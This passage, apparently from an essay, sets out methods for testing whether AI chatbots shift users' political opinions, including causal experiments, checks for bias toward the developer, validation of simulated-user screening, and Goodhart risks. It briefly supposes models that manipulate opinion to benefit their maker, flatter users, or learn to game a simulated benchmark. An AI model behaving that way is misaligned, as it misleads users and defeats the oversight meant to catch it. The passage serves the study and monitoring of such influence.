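**A suspected cause needs testing.** Suppose the readers find that the model's replies often include the poorly supported claim that monthly grants would pay for themselves through economic growth. People who heard this claim became more supportive, but that doesn't prove the claim persuaded them, since it may appear mostly in conversations with users who already seem sympathetic.

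A new experiment can test whether the claim caused the shift by randomly assigning people to talk with the original model, talk with the same model instructed not to make the claim, or have a conversation about travel. If support rises by 0.5 points with the original model and 0.1 with the instructed model, the claim probably caused most of the shift. If it rises by 0.5 with both, the readers found a real error but not the cause. The developer should correct a false statement in either case, without waiting for the experiment.

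Hewitt and colleagues consider a divergence especially concerning if it benefits the company that made the model. Investigators should list the questions that affect the company's interests before they see any results, because with hindsight almost any policy can look good for an AI company. Some of these questions are obvious, such as whether chatbots should use people's past conversations without informing them. Others are less direct, such as whether to support new nuclear plants, which could supply data centres with electricity.

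Comparing the model with its competitors won't always help, since AI companies share many of these interests. If six companies' models all made people more relaxed about the use of their data, none would stand out, but all six would differ from a poll in which people became more wary. A shift that favours the developer is a good reason to have outsiders lead the investigation, since the developer would benefit from finding nothing wrong. It doesn't prove intent, because the model may have learned from text that presents personalisation as a convenience.

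**The developer should decide whether to change the model, then test any change on unseen questions.** Sometimes the model should be left alone, for instance if it gave people accurate information that the poll's briefing lacked. If the model is at fault, the developer might correct one false belief, edit the system prompt or retrain more broadly. The narrowest change that removes the cause is usually best because it is less likely to disturb other behaviour. The developer should still rerun tests of accuracy and refusals in case the model has learned to avoid the subject.

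The final check needs new participants and questions that nobody used in choosing the change. If the model improves on the monthly grants but still makes the same mistake about grants for parents, the change hasn't fixed the underlying problem. Even a secret set of questions becomes less reliable with repeated use. A developer who tries 20 useless fixes, each with a 5% chance of appearing to work, has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one that seems successful.

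This procedure takes weeks and at least several hundred participants, so it is impractical for every small dip in a score. A simple fix may be good enough for a model that uses one party's vocabulary too often. The full investigation makes most sense when a result is large, replicates and concerns people's opinions, because a hasty correction could then replace one unwanted influence with another.

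### Can simulated users raise the alarm?

Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to screen new models with simulated users and to experiment on people only after an unusual result. This is a sensible use of simulation, because people would still provide the evidence for any serious conclusion. But if the simulation wrongly gives a normal result, nobody will run the experiment that could expose the mistake.

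Suppose 10 of 100 new models influence people in a worrying way, and the simulation flags 60% of those and 10% of the rest. It flags 6 worrying models and 9 normal ones, so researchers run 15 human experiments instead of 100 but miss 4 worrying models. To estimate how often the simulation misses worrying models, they would need to run human experiments on a random sample of unflagged models too.

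The existing data are a weak test of whether the simulation can detect a manipulative model. The six models in DeliberationBench influenced people in similar ways, so a simulation that predicted the same average shifts for every model would appear to work well, even though it would make the same prediction for a manipulative one. Researchers should include some deliberately bad models in the validation, such as one instructed to flatter users and another instructed to leave out one side's arguments. Both people and simulated users would talk to these models, and the simulation would have to detect the difference without having seen data from them.

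It would also have to reproduce the spread of opinion and the differences between parties. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that it would. The paper reviews 1,980 simulated discussions, each among five AI agents, on 12 topics from citizens' assemblies. The agents' starting views were only about a third as diverse as those of human participants. Discussion usually brings people's views closer together, but it pushed the agents' views further apart. Giving the agents different personas did not restore the human pattern.

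These failures occurred when agents debated each other, so they might not carry over to a simulated user chatting with a model. But DeliberationBench's least reassuring finding was that AI conversations didn't bring the parties closer together, whereas the polls did. A simulation that gets the spread of opinion wrong would be least reliable on that question.

Cheap simulation also makes Goodhart's law more of a threat. The cost of human experiments has so far discouraged anyone from training directly on DeliberationBench, because no company can recruit thousands of people for every step of a model's training. But a company could reward a model millions of times for moving simulated users in the direction of the polls. The model might then learn what works on simulated users but not on people. Kroner Dale's team could reduce the risk by keeping some simulated users and questions private, and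 by running human experiments on a few models that pass with unusually good scores.
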